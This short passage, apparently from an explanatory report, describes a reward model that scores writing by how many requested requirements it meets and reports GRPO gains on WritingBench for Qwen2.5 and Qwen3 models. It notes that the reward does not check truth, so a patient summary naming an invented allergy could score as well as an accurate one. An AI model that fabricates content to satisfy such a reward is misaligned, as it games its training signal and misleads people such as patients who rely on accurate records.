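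The reward model was almost as good as people at ranking answers by how many requirements they had been written to meet. GRPO training with this reward raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 57.0 to 64.4 on WritingBench, a general writing test, and a newer 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 74.9 to 76.2. However, the reward model learned to judge whether a text fulfills the request, not whether it is true. If a summary is required to include a patient's allergies, one that names an invented allergy can meet the requirement as well as one that names the real one.
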